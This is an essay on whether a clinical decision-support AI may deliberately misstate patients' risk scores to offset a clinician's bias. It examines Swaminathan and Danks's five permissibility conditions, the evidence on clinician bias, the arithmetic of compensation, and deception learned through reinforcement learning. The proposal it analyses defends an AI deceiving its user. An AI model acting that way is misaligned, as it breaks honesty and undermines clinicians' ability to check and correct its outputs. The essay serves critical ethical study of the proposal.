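# May an AI advisor deceive a clinician to counteract the clinician's biases?

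## The case and the conditions proposed for it

A clinical decision-support system is software that gives a clinician a risk score, diagnosis or recommendation about a patient, while the clinician makes the decision. Clinicians ordinarily take the output to be the system's best estimate. At a 2022 meeting of the International Association for Computing and Philosophy, the computer scientist Nandhini Swaminathan and the philosopher David Danks, both at the University of California, San Diego, proposed that if a clinician's racial bias keeps some patients from the care they need, a developer may build the system to misstate how ill those patients are. The misstatement is meant to lead the biased clinician to the right treatment, and the clinician does not know about it.

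Swaminathan and Danks (2023), in *When Can My AI Lie?*, the posted version of that talk, list five conditions under which they consider this permissible. They defend it against two main objections, that it breaks the duty to be truthful and that it fails to respect autonomy (a person's right and ability to make their own decisions). They argue that developers may do this, and leave for later work whether developers are ever obliged to. They expect the same reasoning to apply to recruiters who use hiring software and welfare workers who use child-protection analytics, because their decisions also affect a third person.

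### The clinician has the last word

Swaminathan and Danks describe a traditional decision-support system as one that matches a patient's characteristics against a database of clinical knowledge and returns recommendations for that patient, which the clinician combines with what he or she already knows. They say that 74% of US hospitals used such systems as of 2018, but the source they cite is a page about office-based physicians' electronic records, so the figure deserves little weight. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025) separates decision-support systems from treatment-delivery systems. The distinction matters because a false output can correct for a clinician's biases only where a clinician uses that output to decide on treatment.

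The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians as increasingly reviewing an AI tool's output and deciding whether to accept, reject or revise it. Even an accurate score does not guarantee a good decision, because the clinician can discount it.

The clinician in the original case has racial biases, some conscious and some unconscious. Bias here means a systematic error of judgement, such as underestimating how ill one group of patients is. A clinician who departs from the score for a good clinical reason is not biased in this sense. The system has data on how this clinician has treated similar patients, and based on that data it portrays the new patient's symptoms as more or less severe than they are.

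Suppose the system estimates a Black patient's risk at 30%, treatment should start at 30%, and the clinician habitually discounts Black patients' scores by a third. If the screen shows 30%, he acts as though the risk were 20% and sends the patient home. If it shows 45%, he acts as though the risk were 30% and treats the patient. Adjusting an output to offset the reader's expected error is called compensation.

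*Bias Mitigation via Compensation in Multi-agent Systems* (Swaminathan, 2024), a master's thesis that Danks supervised, considers two existing kinds of remedy for bias. One gives users feedback and suggestions in real time, which biased users may ignore. The other infers a bias from the user's past decisions and corrects the final result, as when software raises candidates whom a recruiter has consistently ranked too low. This bypasses the decision-maker, and Swaminathan objects that it does nothing for his skill. Compensation is supposed to avoid both confronting the clinician and bypassing him, since he still makes the decision, although he bases it on a false premise.

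Her worked version of the case has three possible situations (the clinician's treatment is too aggressive, correct or too conservative) and three possible responses (understate the illness, leave the estimate alone or exaggerate the symptoms). It also assumes that the developer already knows what the clinician will do. The argument depends heavily on that assumption, because without it a developer cannot tell which way to adjust, or by how much.

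A later paper, *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation* (Swaminathan and Danks, 2024), changes the example to a doctor who wants to perform novel and interesting operations and so tends to judge patients sicker than they are. The system learns to report them as less sick. A system that adapts to the whole team's results can learn to do this without anyone writing the rule. Unlike the first doctor, this one has a competing goal, whereas a clinician with an unconscious bias may sincerely want what everyone else wants and get it wrong. This difference affects the conditions below.

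### Which outputs deceive

To deceive someone is to intentionally cause or sustain their belief in something one takes to be false, whether through a false statement or a true one chosen to mislead. Swaminathan agrees that true statements can deceive. She cites a common account on which the deceiver aims to make the deceived person act against their own interests for the deceiver's gain. That account would rule out benevolent deception by definition, so her working definition drops the selfish aim. On her definition, a system behaves deceptively when it systematically causes false beliefs in order to improve the human and the system's joint chances of success.

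Her definition also does not require intention, which avoids the question of what software can intend. *Clinical LLM Deception Raises Safety Governance Concerns* reports on an article in *The Lancet Digital Health* that likewise does not attribute human-like intent to language models. The article counts a model as deceptive when it misrepresents its reasoning or capabilities so that an output looks more credible, and distinguishes this from hallucination, where a model fabricates something because of a gap in its knowledge. The question of intent matters less in the clinician's case, because a human developer designs the adjustment or knowingly leaves it running.

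A false severity score is the clearest example of deception. A clinician who sees 45% wrongly believes that this is the system's estimate. He also forms a false belief about the patient, unless he discounts the score by exactly enough to cancel the error. In that case his final view of the patient may be accurate, but he is still mistaken about the system's estimate and would give the wrong reasons for his view if a colleague asked.

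An AI advisor can overstate its confidence without changing the score. For example, it might show its real estimate of 30% but present it as firm when the data behind it are thin. The clinician is then misled about the strength of the evidence. This could well work. AHRQ warns that clinicians may over-trust polished outputs that appear confident and come with no explanation.

A misleading explanation pairs a score with reasons that did not produce it, chosen because this clinician finds them persuasive. It deceives even when the score is right, because the clinician believes he is checking the system's reasoning when he is not. A study in *JAMA* suggests that he might not notice. According to Michigan Engineering, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants assessed real cases of respiratory failure with the help of an AI model's ratings for pneumonia, heart failure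 and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a randomly chosen half also received an explanation of the model's decision. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that biased models could fool clinicians even with explanations. The study tested faulty models, not benevolent ones, but it bears on both because the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic open to clinicians' review as a safeguard.

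Selective omission is harder to classify, because every summary leaves things out and dropping irrelevant findings deceives nobody. A summary is deceptive when the clinician reasonably assumes it is balanced, but the developer has designed the system to omit reassuring results so that the patient seems sicker. Swaminathan discusses a system that releases information selectively to manipulate a decision, but her example goes well beyond omission. In it, the system exaggerates the severity or frequency of symptoms in a patient's digital record so that a doctor who tends to dismiss rare conditions will test for them. A distorted score misleads the person looking at the screen, but a distorted record can also mislead every nurse, pharmacist and specialist who opens it afterwards, most of whom do not share the doctor's bias and will not correct for the distortion.

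A nudge steers a decision by changing how choices appear, without removing any options. Listing the guideline treatment first is a nudge, and so is asking a clinician to give a written reason before departing from it. Neither depends on a false belief, but some nudges can be deceptive. Suppose a red banner appears only for patients whom a clinician tends to undertreat, and he reads it as a sign of clinical severity. Every word on the banner may be true, but the developer is relying on him to misread it.

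Compensation deceives only when the user believes the output is the system's real estimate. A score labeled "adjusted for your past decisions" would compensate openly, but the clinician might then undo the adjustment, which is presumably why Swaminathan and Danks wrote about adjustments unknown to the user.

### The developer's act, and why it is not simple paternalism

Swaminathan and Danks judge the developer's conduct, although the question in the title of their 2023 text is about what "my AI" may do. They ask what developers owe when they have good reason to expect that a user's biases will spoil the decision. The moral choice therefore falls to someone who has usually never met the patient, holds no clinical responsibility for the case, and decides in advance for many encounters at once. The text is not wholly consistent about this, since its last condition assigns a task to the AI system,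 even though only people can be held accountable for whether the system does it.

In the later paper, Swaminathan and Danks explain why "paternalism" is a poor label for the proposal, even though it initially looks like a developer imposing their judgement on a doctor. Paternalism, in the standard sense, is constraining someone's options for that person's own benefit and against their stated preferences. Here the developer interferes with the clinician for the patient's benefit, which is more like lying to one person to protect another. The literature on paternalism is about whether a competent adult may be left to make his own mistakes, a question that hardly arises when the mistakes harm someone else.

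In her thesis, Swaminathan wavers on whether compensation is paternalistic. In her chapter on modelling, she calls it "a form of paternalism" because it subjects the human to interventions he does not want. In the next chapter, she calls the framework fundamentally non-paternalistic because it serves the patient. The second description fits the clinician's case better, but two paternalistic elements remain. First, Swaminathan and Danks also claim that the deception improves the clinician's own competence. If that is part of the justification, he is deceived partly for his own good. Second, nobody has asked the patient, and a developer who decides what is good for patients without asking may be paternalistic towards them. Swaminathan recognises this danger, and she holds that when the objectively better action conflicts with the affected person's preference, the system should follow the preference,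 even a mistaken one.

This removes the objection that the developer is treating a competent professional like a child. It doesn't make the deception permissible, because the objection that the developer is lying to the clinician remains.

### The five conditions and their versions

In the 2023 text a developer may modify the algorithm when:

1. there is a justified belief that the user's biases harm the target, the person whom the decision affects;
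2. there is a justified belief that the target would consent to the deception if they knew of it in advance;
3. the moral objective that justifies the infringement has a realistic prospect of success;
4. the method of deception is as minimal as possible for achieving the main goal;
5. the AI system seeks to minimise the negative effects of the deception.

The second condition concerns hypothetical consent, the agreement a person would give if asked beforehand. In the clinician's case the target is the patient, so the patient's consent counts, even though the developer deceives the clinician. To check the fourth and fifth conditions, Swaminathan and Danks suggest that the system examine whether it could defend its output before a body of reasonable people, such as a professional association or a court. The software does this internally, without consulting an actual body.

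Swaminathan's thesis puts the listed conditions in order. The developer first assembles evidence from the clinician's history and earlier patients' documents. The system then estimates whether the patient would agree by checking whether the action fits the patient's stated preferences and whether the risk is minimal and within what the patient has accepted before. If the patient would agree, she writes, the deception in effect becomes permissible and possibly even required. This makes the decision depend almost entirely on the second condition, before the system has reached the fourth and fifth.

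The 2024 paper revises the list of conditions. It uses G for the team's external goal (accurate diagnosis, for example) and H for the goal the human is really pursuing. The first condition now requires good evidence rather than a justified belief, and the evidence must concern the human's "specific values" rather than his biases. The second now depends on what a reasonable person in the patient's place would accept. A patient known to detest any manipulation of her doctor could therefore be a beneficiary, provided that most sensible people would agree to it, whereas the earlier wording excluded her. The third still requires G to be achievable, but now also requires it to have significantly more moral weight than H.

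The logical status of the list also changes. In 2023 Swaminathan and Danks call its features "both necessary and sufficient" for permissibility. In 2024 the features are described in a footnote as sufficient only, and compensation may be permissible in other circumstances too. A proposal that fails one condition is therefore impermissible under the 2023 version but might still be justified in some other way under the 2024 version. Under both, a proposal that meets all five conditions is permissible, so a critic has to find a case that meets all five and is still wrong. Swaminathan is more cautious in the thesis, describing the list as a checklist that does not remove the need for judgement.

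### The older list behind it

Much of this comes from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, a standard text of medical ethics. They treat duties such as truthfulness as prima facie duties, which bind unless a weightier duty conflicts with them. *Compassionate Principlism*, a critical discussion of their approach, retells their example of a physician who has promised to take her son to the library but has a patient who needs her to stay late. She considers how urgent the trip is, whether it can wait and whether a colleague could take the case. If the patient is likely to die without her, her duty to the patient outweighs the promise.

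Beauchamp and Childress add six conditions for overriding such a duty, so that this weighing does not rest on intuition alone. *Challenging Operations* (Clarinval and Biller-Andorno, 2014), an ethical framework for humanitarian aid workers, cites them from the 2009 edition. Swaminathan and Danks's third, fourth and fifth conditions follow the older list almost word for word, with "deception" replacing "infringement" in the fourth and fifth. The table compares the two lists.

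| Beauchamp and Childress | Swaminathan and Danks, 2023 | Swaminathan and Danks, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Better reasons favour the overriding norm than the infringed one | No numbered condition | Condition 3, in part: G weighs significantly more than H |
| The objective has a realistic prospect of achievement | Condition 3 | Condition 3, in part |
| No morally preferable alternative is available | No numbered condition; alternatives appear in the conclusion | No numbered condition; alternatives appear just after the list |
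| The infringement is the least that will achieve the goal | Condition 4 | Condition 4 |
| The agent minimises the negative effects | Condition 5 | Condition 5 |
| The agent treats all affected parties impartially | No condition | No condition |
| No counterpart | Condition 1: harm from the user's bias | Condition 1: harm from the user's values |
| No counterpart | Condition 2: the target would consent | Condition 2: a reasonable target would consent |

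The new clause about moral weight makes a different comparison from the missing first item, though the two look similar. Beauchamp and Childress would have the developer weigh the reasons for helping the patient against the reasons for being truthful to the clinician. The 2024 condition weighs the patient's good (G) against the clinician's private goal (H). A wish to favour one race has no moral weight, so G outweighs it before the developer has considered the duty of honesty. If the bias is unconscious, the clinician may share G entirely and have no H for it to outweigh.

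All three texts do mention alternatives to deception, but outside the numbered lists. The 2023 text mentions colleagues' duty to report a deficient doctor but dismisses it as difficult and ineffective against bias. Its conclusion then describes the framework as including a search for other solutions "before resorting to deception". The 2024 paper adds after its list that of course one ought not to deceive or compensate if there is some other way to reach the moral goal. This is hard to reconcile with the footnote on sufficiency. If the five conditions suffice, a developer who meets them may deceive even when an honest method would have worked, which the sentence after the list forbids.

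Swaminathan's thesis offers a solution. Its fourth condition requires the least possible deception, and she argues that a developer who finds an effective honest method must therefore use it, since no deception is less than a little. Allen and Selgelid (2017), in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, give this some support. They examine a public health framework by Childress and colleagues, which requires an infringement to be both necessary and the least possible, and argue that these two requirements are logically equivalent as stated. If paying tuberculosis patients to finish their treatment works as well as detaining them, detention is unnecessary and, for the same reason, not the least possible infringement.

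The equivalence holds only if the comparison covers every option and every kind of moral objection. The 2023 wording requires the most minimal "method of deception", which appears to compare deceptions only with one another and leave out honest methods. The thesis wording includes honest methods but compares options only by how deceptive they are. The least deceptive option may not be morally preferable, since suspending a clinician on weak evidence involves no deception but could be a worse way to treat him. Allen and Selgelid also note that the necessity condition compares only equally effective interventions. If a false score protects more patients than an honest warning does, the condition does not determine which to use, and the developer must still weigh the extra benefit against the lie. An assessor would do better to list "no morally preferable alternative" as a separate condition.

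No similar repair is available for impartiality, which is missing from every version of the conditions. The conditions concern the patient being treated, but other patients and the clinician also have a stake. Swaminathan and Danks say that the altered score should prompt suitable "resource allocation", but a bed or a specialist's hour given to one patient because of an exaggerated score may be taken from another whose score was accurate. The clinician's position resembles a case that Clarinval and Biller-Andorno describe, in which aid workers in a war zone believed they were distributing food to relieve hunger, when the organisation's main aim was to win the acceptance of local leaders. The workers learned this after fighting broke out near the site, and felt deceived and abused. The two ethicists acknowledge that better relations with local leaders might well have made the staff safer,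 but still judge that the organisation failed to respect people who were running a risk without knowing what it was for. A clinician who signs for a treatment because of a false score is also answerable for a decision whose real grounds he does not know. An impartial developer would have to count that against the plan, but the fifth condition covers it only if someone thinks to list it among the negative effects.

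## Is there good evidence that this clinician is biased?

The first condition requires a justified belief that the clinician's bias harms patients. To support their example, Swaminathan and Danks cite two works on racial inequality in health. One of them, the US National Academies' *Unequal Treatment* (2003), describes American medicine as a whole, but a developer who plans to mislead a particular clinician also needs evidence about that clinician.

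### What studies of unequal treatment have found

The 2003 report found that racial and ethnic minorities in the United States tended to receive lower-quality care than white patients, even when studies controlled for insurance and income. It called a gap in care a disparity only if access, clinical need and patients' preferences did not explain it. It defined discrimination as the part of a disparity that comes from clinicians' prejudice, stereotypes and uncertainty, and attributed the rest to the way health systems and the law operate.

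The National Academies committee was much more cautious about discrimination than about disparities. Its chapter on the clinical encounter, *Assessing Potential Sources of Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Care*, reports "no direct evidence" that clinicians' prejudice affects the quality of minority patients' care. It concludes only that bias, stereotyping, prejudice and clinical uncertainty "may contribute" to disparities, and it calls the evidence for this strong but circumstantial.

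The best-known experiment in that chapter shows how easily people exaggerate such evidence when they repeat it. In 1999 Schulman and colleagues showed 720 physicians videos of actors describing chest pain. The published figures suggested that physicians were 40% less likely to refer Black patients for cardiac catheterization, a procedure for examining the heart's arteries. But the 40% was a reduction in the odds of referral, not the rate. At a referral rate of 90% the odds are 9 to 1, and cutting them by 40% gives 5.4 to 1, or a rate of 84%. Critics recalculated the gap as 7% and found that it came entirely from Black women, whom physicians referred about 12% less often than everyone else. In *Theory vs. Evidence*, a sceptical essay on unconscious bias in medicine, Justman (2025) adds that the journal's editors traced the result largely to responses to one 70-year-old Black actress.

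In another experiment in the chapter, primary care physicians read cases of back pain and kidney stones. Male physicians prescribed twice as much hydrocodone, an opioid painkiller, to white patients as to Black patients, and female physicians did the reverse. Few other studies have replicated this, according to the chapter. If the finding is right, an average over all physicians would hide two opposite errors, and a system that applied the average to everyone would shift many clinicians' prescribing in the wrong direction.

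The National Academies' successor report, *Ending Unequal Treatment* (2024), describes the 2003 findings in stronger terms than the original. It presents clinicians' stereotyping and prejudice as a critically important factor that "consistently caused" them to misdiagnose and undertreat minority patients. Anyone who sees that claim in a developer's proposal should check it against the 2003 text. But the 2024 report's chapter on care delivery also cites newer studies linking implicit (unconscious) bias to decisions about pain, heart disease, diabetes and HIV.

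Some of the most direct evidence comes from standardised patients, people trained to present the same case in the same way to every doctor. *The social and behavioral influences (SBI) study* used Black and white standardised patients with advanced cancer pain, which controls for most differences between real patients. The researchers measured physicians' implicit bias with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly a person pairs Black or white faces with positive or negative words. *Is physician implicit bias associated with differences in care by patient race* reports that bias scores were associated with clinically meaningful racial differences in some aspects of care. Whether physicians favoured white or Black patients depended on the score. Those with low implicit bias tended to favour Black patients, and the paper calls for more research on why. A developer therefore cannot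 assume that a clinician with a low score treats patients even-handedly, or use the score to estimate the size of a clinician's error.

Other studies have found no sign of bias. In a small pilot on sickle cell pain, *Initial evaluation of an intervention to address provider implicit bias*, the race of a virtual patient had no detectable effect on how clinicians rated treatment plans. Justman quotes a 2018 review in which four studies linked implicit bias to care or outcomes and eight found no association. He concludes that only one trial has shown unconscious bias affecting clinical decisions, but the cancer-pain results make that hard to accept. Null results from written cases are also weak evidence of fairness, because clinicians can read the cases at leisure, and the 2003 committee expected stereotypes to do most harm under time pressure. It is reasonable to believe that bias affects some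 clinical decisions, but it is uncertain how much it affects them and which clinicians are biased.

Compensation also assumes that the clinician's bias leads him to discount accurate scores for one group. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, describe an online experiment on criminal justice in which participants judged Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. They knew of no similar study in healthcare. If a clinician has never used the system, evidence that he treats groups unequally does not show how he will respond to its scores.

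### From a group to one clinician

Suppose a hospital examines one clinician's treatment of two groups of 60 patients, all equally ill by the system's estimate. He treats 42 patients in one group (70%) and 35 in the other (58%), a gap of 12 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much such a gap varies by chance, is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 60 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 60) ≈ 0.087, or 8.7 points.

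The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 5 points in the opposite direction to 29 points in the observed direction. A clinician who treated both groups alike would show a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, about one time in six.

Nor do these figures clear him. With 60 patients per group, a test at the 5% significance level would detect a real 12-point gap only about 28% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time (80% power) takes about 247 patients per group:

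(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.58 × 0.42) / 0.12² ≈ 247.

For many conditions a clinician would need years to see that many comparable patients in each group, and his habits could change in the meantime.

More data does not solve the problem if a hospital screens many clinicians at once. Suppose 100 of 1,000 clinicians are biased, and the screen flags 80% of them but also 5% of the other 900. It then flags 80 biased clinicians and 45 unbiased ones, so 36% of those flagged are not biased. That percentage depends on how common bias is and how much data the hospital has for each clinician.

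| Biased clinicians among 1,000 | Share of them caught | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 100 | 28% (60 patients per group) | 28 | 45 | 62% |
| 300 | 80% | 240 | 35 | 13% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The 2003 committee found no survey data suggesting that even a small share of health professionals held biases against minorities, and considered such data hard to collect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same arithmetic with a mammogram that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it, yet physicians often put the figure at 80%. A developer makes a similar mistake by treating a result significant at the 5% level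 as a 95% chance that the clinician is biased.

The hospital could test the flagged clinicians again on new patients. Using the figures in the first row, about 64 of the 80 biased clinicians would be flagged again but only about 2 of the 45 others, so about 3% of those flagged twice would have been flagged by chance. The second test would miss some biased clinicians, but that is reasonable if flagged clinicians are going to be deceived. Retesting protects only against chance, though, and a gap caused by something other than bias or chance will probably appear again in the new data.

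### Other causes of the gap

Case mix is the most familiar alternative explanation. Patients in one group may have more coexisting illnesses or arrive at a later stage of disease, so a treatment suits fewer of them. Justman recounts a study of 1.7 million hospital discharge records in which Black patients were less likely to receive major procedures for 37 of 77 conditions. The researchers did not allege bias, because the records lacked clinical detail and left out economic factors such as whether patients could afford their share of the cost. Later studies with better clinical data still found disparities, so case mix is unlikely to explain the whole national pattern, though it could still explain all of one clinician's gap.

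Patients' choices can also contribute to a gap in treatment. The 2003 committee found that minority patients refused recommended treatment somewhat more often than white patients, but that the differences were small and did not fully explain disparities. The committee counted a choice as a genuine preference only if the patient had full and accurate information, so a clinician may still be partly responsible for a refusal. The 2024 report describes a trial that randomly assigned 1,300 Black men to a Black or a non-Black male doctor. The men who saw Black doctors were more likely to choose preventive services, especially invasive ones. That difference could come from trust or better communication, without any doctor misjudging how ill a patient was. If a clinician's gap arises in this way, he may already believe the correct severity score, and exaggerating it would not address the cause.

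A third possibility is that the clinician has information the system lacks. He may have noticed that a patient is too frail for the treatment, or learned that she reacted badly to it at another hospital. If such facts are more common in one group, the records will show a gap in treatment rates between patients who are otherwise identical in the system's data. The developer can check for this by having other clinicians read a sample of full charts with the patients' race removed, although a chart will not contain everything the clinician saw.

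### Bias and defensible disagreement

A clinician may also have the same information as the system but disagree about when treatment is worthwhile. Suppose the guideline recommends treatment from a risk of 30%, but he treats only above 40% because he gives more weight to side effects. All 120 patients in the example have a risk above 30%. If 42 in one group and 35 in the other are above 40%, he will treat 70% of the first group and 58% of the second while applying the same rule to everyone. The two groups are "equally ill" only in the sense that the guideline recommends treating all of them. The gap would disappear if we compared patients with the same risk score.

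His rule might even be better than the guideline. In the dispute over the chest-pain experiment, critics objected that nobody had shown that more catheterization meant better care. We can't tell from a gap which group is getting the wrong treatment, and the clinician may be overtreating the 70%. This matters more under the 2024 version of the first condition, which requires evidence about the clinician's values, because a careful doctor may value intervening less.

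A clinician can treat patients unequally even when he reasons soundly from what he has understood. The 2003 committee explained this with Bayes' rule, which combines a prior belief with new evidence according to how reliable the evidence is. Suppose a doctor starts with a 20% estimate of heart disease for each of two patients, and both describe the same pain. He understands the first patient well. Among patients like this, he hears that description from 90% of those with the disease and 10% of those without it, so his estimate rises to 69%. With the second patient, misunderstandings change those figures to 70% and 30%, so his estimate rises only to 37%. If he orders tests above 50%, only the first patient gets them, even though he regards the two equally and has combined the evidence correctly. Misunderstanding can also lead to more treatment, as when a psychiatrist who cannot follow a patient's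 account after a suicide attempt commits him to hospital to be safe. The poorly understood patient is still worse served, but the cause is poor communication, which can lead to too little treatment in one case and too much in another.

Bias is the better explanation when the clinician treats two groups of patients differently at the same level of risk, cannot give a clinical reason that he applies to both groups, and has worse results with the patients he leaves untreated. Those results need careful interpretation, because untreated patients may do worse for reasons outside his control.

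It also helps to separate a clinician's general style from his treatment of one group. Emergency physicians in the same hospital admit similar patients at very different rates, and *Analysis of Consistency in Emergency Department Physician Variation in Propensity for Admission* examines whether those who admit many white patients also admit many patients of other races. A physician who admits few patients of any race probably has a high threshold for admission. If physicians' rankings by admission rate changed markedly from one racial group to another, that would suggest individual bias but, according to the paper, would not confirm it. Stable rankings would count against individual bias, since biases are unlikely to be the same size in every physician. However, the test would miss a bias that all the physicians shared equally, because it would leave the rankings unchanged.

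Studies that account statistically for individual clinicians often do so for purposes other than measuring each one's bias. The planned analysis in the cancer-pain study gives each physician a random intercept, an allowance for that physician's general tendency. It does not estimate how far each physician's racial gap departs from the average, which would take a separate random slope for race. Even with that slope, the estimate for a clinician with few patients would come mostly from his colleagues' behaviour. A developer who uses such a model should be able to show how much of the estimate of a clinician's bias is based on his own patients.

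### When the system is the biased party

The system's estimate, used so far as the standard for judging the clinician, may itself be wrong. Grote and Keeling cite an algorithm for allocating health resources that used patients' healthcare costs to measure need, which put Black patients at a disadvantage. Clinical records have similar problems. Medical Economics (2024), summarising the National Academies' report, notes that minority patients in emergency departments receive less acute triage scores, the ratings used to decide who needs care first. If those scores understate how ill the patients are, a model trained on them will too.

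Written notes are no more reliable. *Examining Linguistic Differences in Electronic Health Records for Diverse Patients With Diabetes* found that differences between physicians accounted for about 41% of the variation in negative adjectives, and differences between patients for about 7%. Several kinds of wording also differed by patients' race or ethnicity. A system that reads such notes may treat the writer's attitude as a fact about the patient. Language models can also be biased. In 2023, *ChatGPT Exhibits Gender and Racial Biases in Acute Coronary Syndrome Management* reported that gender and race affected the recommendations of ChatGPT 3.5, a now outdated model, for patients with acute heart problems. Asking the model to explain its recommendations reduced the bias.

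The clinician's record, which the developer uses as evidence against him, may also include errors caused by a biased system he has worked with for years. In the University of Michigan study of respiratory failure, accurate models improved clinicians' diagnoses and biased models made them seriously worse. Von Felten and colleagues found a related effect when 46 lay participants diagnosed fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The participants already tended to ignore how rare dengue is, and a model trained on too many dengue cases made this worse.

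Research on knee pain shows how the system could be biased instead of the clinician. Doctors grade arthritis on X-rays with a scale that researchers developed in the 1960s in a white British population. Grote and Keeling describe a study in which Pierson and colleagues instead trained an algorithm on a diverse group of patients, 20% of them Black, to predict the pain they reported. Its scores accounted for much more of the extra pain among disadvantaged patients than the standard grades did, although the researchers could not say which features of the knee it was detecting. A clinician might use a decision-support system built on the old scale but believe his Black patients when they say they are in severe pain. He would refer them for surgery more often than their grades suggest, and the system's data would show him consistently departing from the grades for one racial group. A developer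 who trusted the scale would conclude that he was biased and have the system understate these patients' illness. Before that happens, someone has to check both the clinician's and the system's judgments against a measure that neither produced, such as patients' own reports of pain or how they fared afterwards.

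## Would a false output improve the decision?

Suppose a developer has established that the clinician underrates one group of patients and that the system's estimates for them are accurate. The third condition still requires a realistic prospect that the deception will achieve its goal. That depends on joint performance, the quality of the decisions that clinician and system reach together, which can be poor even when the system alone is very accurate. A false score is useful only if it leads to better joint decisions than the true score would.

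### How far the score has to move

The clinician in the first example took a third off whatever number he saw. Most clinicians have also examined the patient and formed their own view, and a weighted average is a simple way to model this:

final estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × own estimate

The reliance weight, w, is the share of the final estimate that comes from the system's output. A clinician with w = 0 ignores the system, and one with w = 1 adopts its score.

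Suppose a patient's true risk is 34% and the clinician treats at 30% or above. His bias leads him to estimate the risk at 18%, and his reliance weight is 0.5. If the system shows the true 34%, his final estimate is 0.5 × 34 + 0.5 × 18 = 26%, and he does not treat. A false score of 42% raises his final estimate to 30%, so he treats. A false score of 50% raises it to 34%, the true risk.

To get the general rule, let T be the true risk and e the amount by which the clinician underestimates it. The developer adds a correction c to the score and wants the final estimate to equal T:

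w(T + c) + (1 − w)(T − e) = T

The T terms cancel, which leaves wc = (1 − w)e, and so

c = e × (1 − w) / w

The less weight (w) a clinician gives the AI's output, the further the developer has to move that output from the true risk. For an error of 16 points, the correction is 16 points when w = 0.5 and 48 points when w = 0.25. In the second case, the screen shows 82% for a patient whose risk is 34%.

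| Reliance weight | Final estimate with the honest score | Score that just reaches 30% | Score that restores 34% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 30%, so he treats | 34%, the honest score | 39% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 42% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 66% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 20% | None (138%) | None (178%) |

A false score can therefore change this decision only if the clinician gives the score a weight between about 0.15 and 0.75. At 0.75 or above, the AI's actual score is enough to bring the clinician to 30%, and below about 0.15 even a score of 100% would not be.

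The fourth condition, which requires the least deception that will work, seems to favour showing 42% rather than 50%. But 42% leaves no margin for error. If the clinician puts the risk at 16% instead of 18%, his final estimate is 29%, he does not treat, and the developer has deceived him without benefit. Showing 50% is more reliable but does more damage if the developer has misjudged him.

### When the developer is wrong about the clinician

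Suppose the clinician is unbiased, but the system still adds 16 points to every score. His own estimate equals the true risk, so with w = 0.5 his final estimate is 8 points too high. He wrongly treats every patient with a true risk from 22% to just under 30%.

In general, a biased clinician who sees honest scores estimates the risk too low by (1 − w)e. In the example, he fails to treat patients with a true risk from 30% to just under 38%. The false score corrects this error by raising his estimate by wc, which equals (1 − w)e, but it makes an unbiased clinician's estimate too high by the same amount.

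Whether this is a good trade depends partly on how many patients fall in each range. At the treatment threshold, a 30% risk, the expected benefits and harms of treatment are equal. If both change steadily with risk, treating a patient at 25% does as much expected harm as failing to treat one at 35%. With equal numbers of patients in the two ranges, compensation does more good than harm if over half of the clinicians it targets are biased. But low-risk patients often outnumber high-risk ones. If there are twice as many patients in the lower range, more than two-thirds of the targeted clinicians must be biased. If 36% of the clinicians a screen flags are unbiased, compensation would do more good than harm in the first case but slightly more harm than good in the second.

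A more careful developer could raise only scores of 30% or higher. An unbiased clinician would have treated these patients anyway, so the exaggeration would not change his decisions. This is much better than raising every score, but it works only if the system is right. Suppose the system estimates a patient's risk at 32%, while the true risk is 24% and an unbiased clinician also estimates 24%. With the unaltered score, his final estimate is 28%, and he rightly does not treat. If the system adds 16 points, he sees 48%, arrives at 36% and treats. The clinician's judgement is partly meant to catch the system's mistakes, and raising the score weakens that check.

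The developer also has to know the reliance weight, which can change with the order of information on a screen. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it before making their own judgement. Suppose a developer adds 48 points for a biased clinician with a weight of 0.25, and a new screen layout then raises his weight to 0.5. His final estimates for the patients the developer meant to help are now 16 points too high, and he treats some whose true risk is only 14%.

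A clinician with an average weight of 0.5 might move halfway toward every score, or he might ignore half of the scores and fully adopt the rest. In the second case, an honest score of 34% leaves him at either 18% or 34%, while a false score of 50% leaves him at either 18% or 50%. He treats in the same half of cases either way, so the lie gains nothing unless a more alarming score makes him consult the system more often. People do seem to behave partly like this. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found that people changed their answers at all after seeing advice only about half the time, with rates between 35% and 56% on different tasks.

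### Compensation that a system learns for itself

Swaminathan and Danks argue that a system can find the correction through reinforcement learning, so a developer does not have to work it out by hand. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different outputs, receives a reward that depends on the result, and shifts towards the outputs that brought more reward. Suppose the reward depends on whether the patient gets the right treatment. Accurate scores bring the most reward if the clinician responds ideally to them, but if he underrates the patient, a score above the accurate one may bring more.

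The argument is sound, but it shows only that a system will do better by changing its output whenever some other output earns a higher reward with this particular partner. It does not show that such an output exists in a given clinic, or that the reward measures what is good for patients. Swaminathan and Danks also assume that each case is independent of what the system did before, which leaves out a clinician who gradually changes how he reads the scores. And to discover that 50% works better than 34%, a system that learns by trial must show clinicians both. If it learns on the ward, some patients will be treated by clinicians who were shown the scores that work badly.

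Swaminathan tested the idea in a simulation with two computer programs, A and B. A holds a number and sends B a signal, which may or may not be that number, and B answers with a number. Both gain a point if A's number and B's answer add up to 10, and both lose a point otherwise. Each program keeps a table of how well its choices have worked and updates it after every round. In one version, B learns throughout. In the other, B stops learning after the first fifth of the rounds, to imitate anchoring bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on early information.

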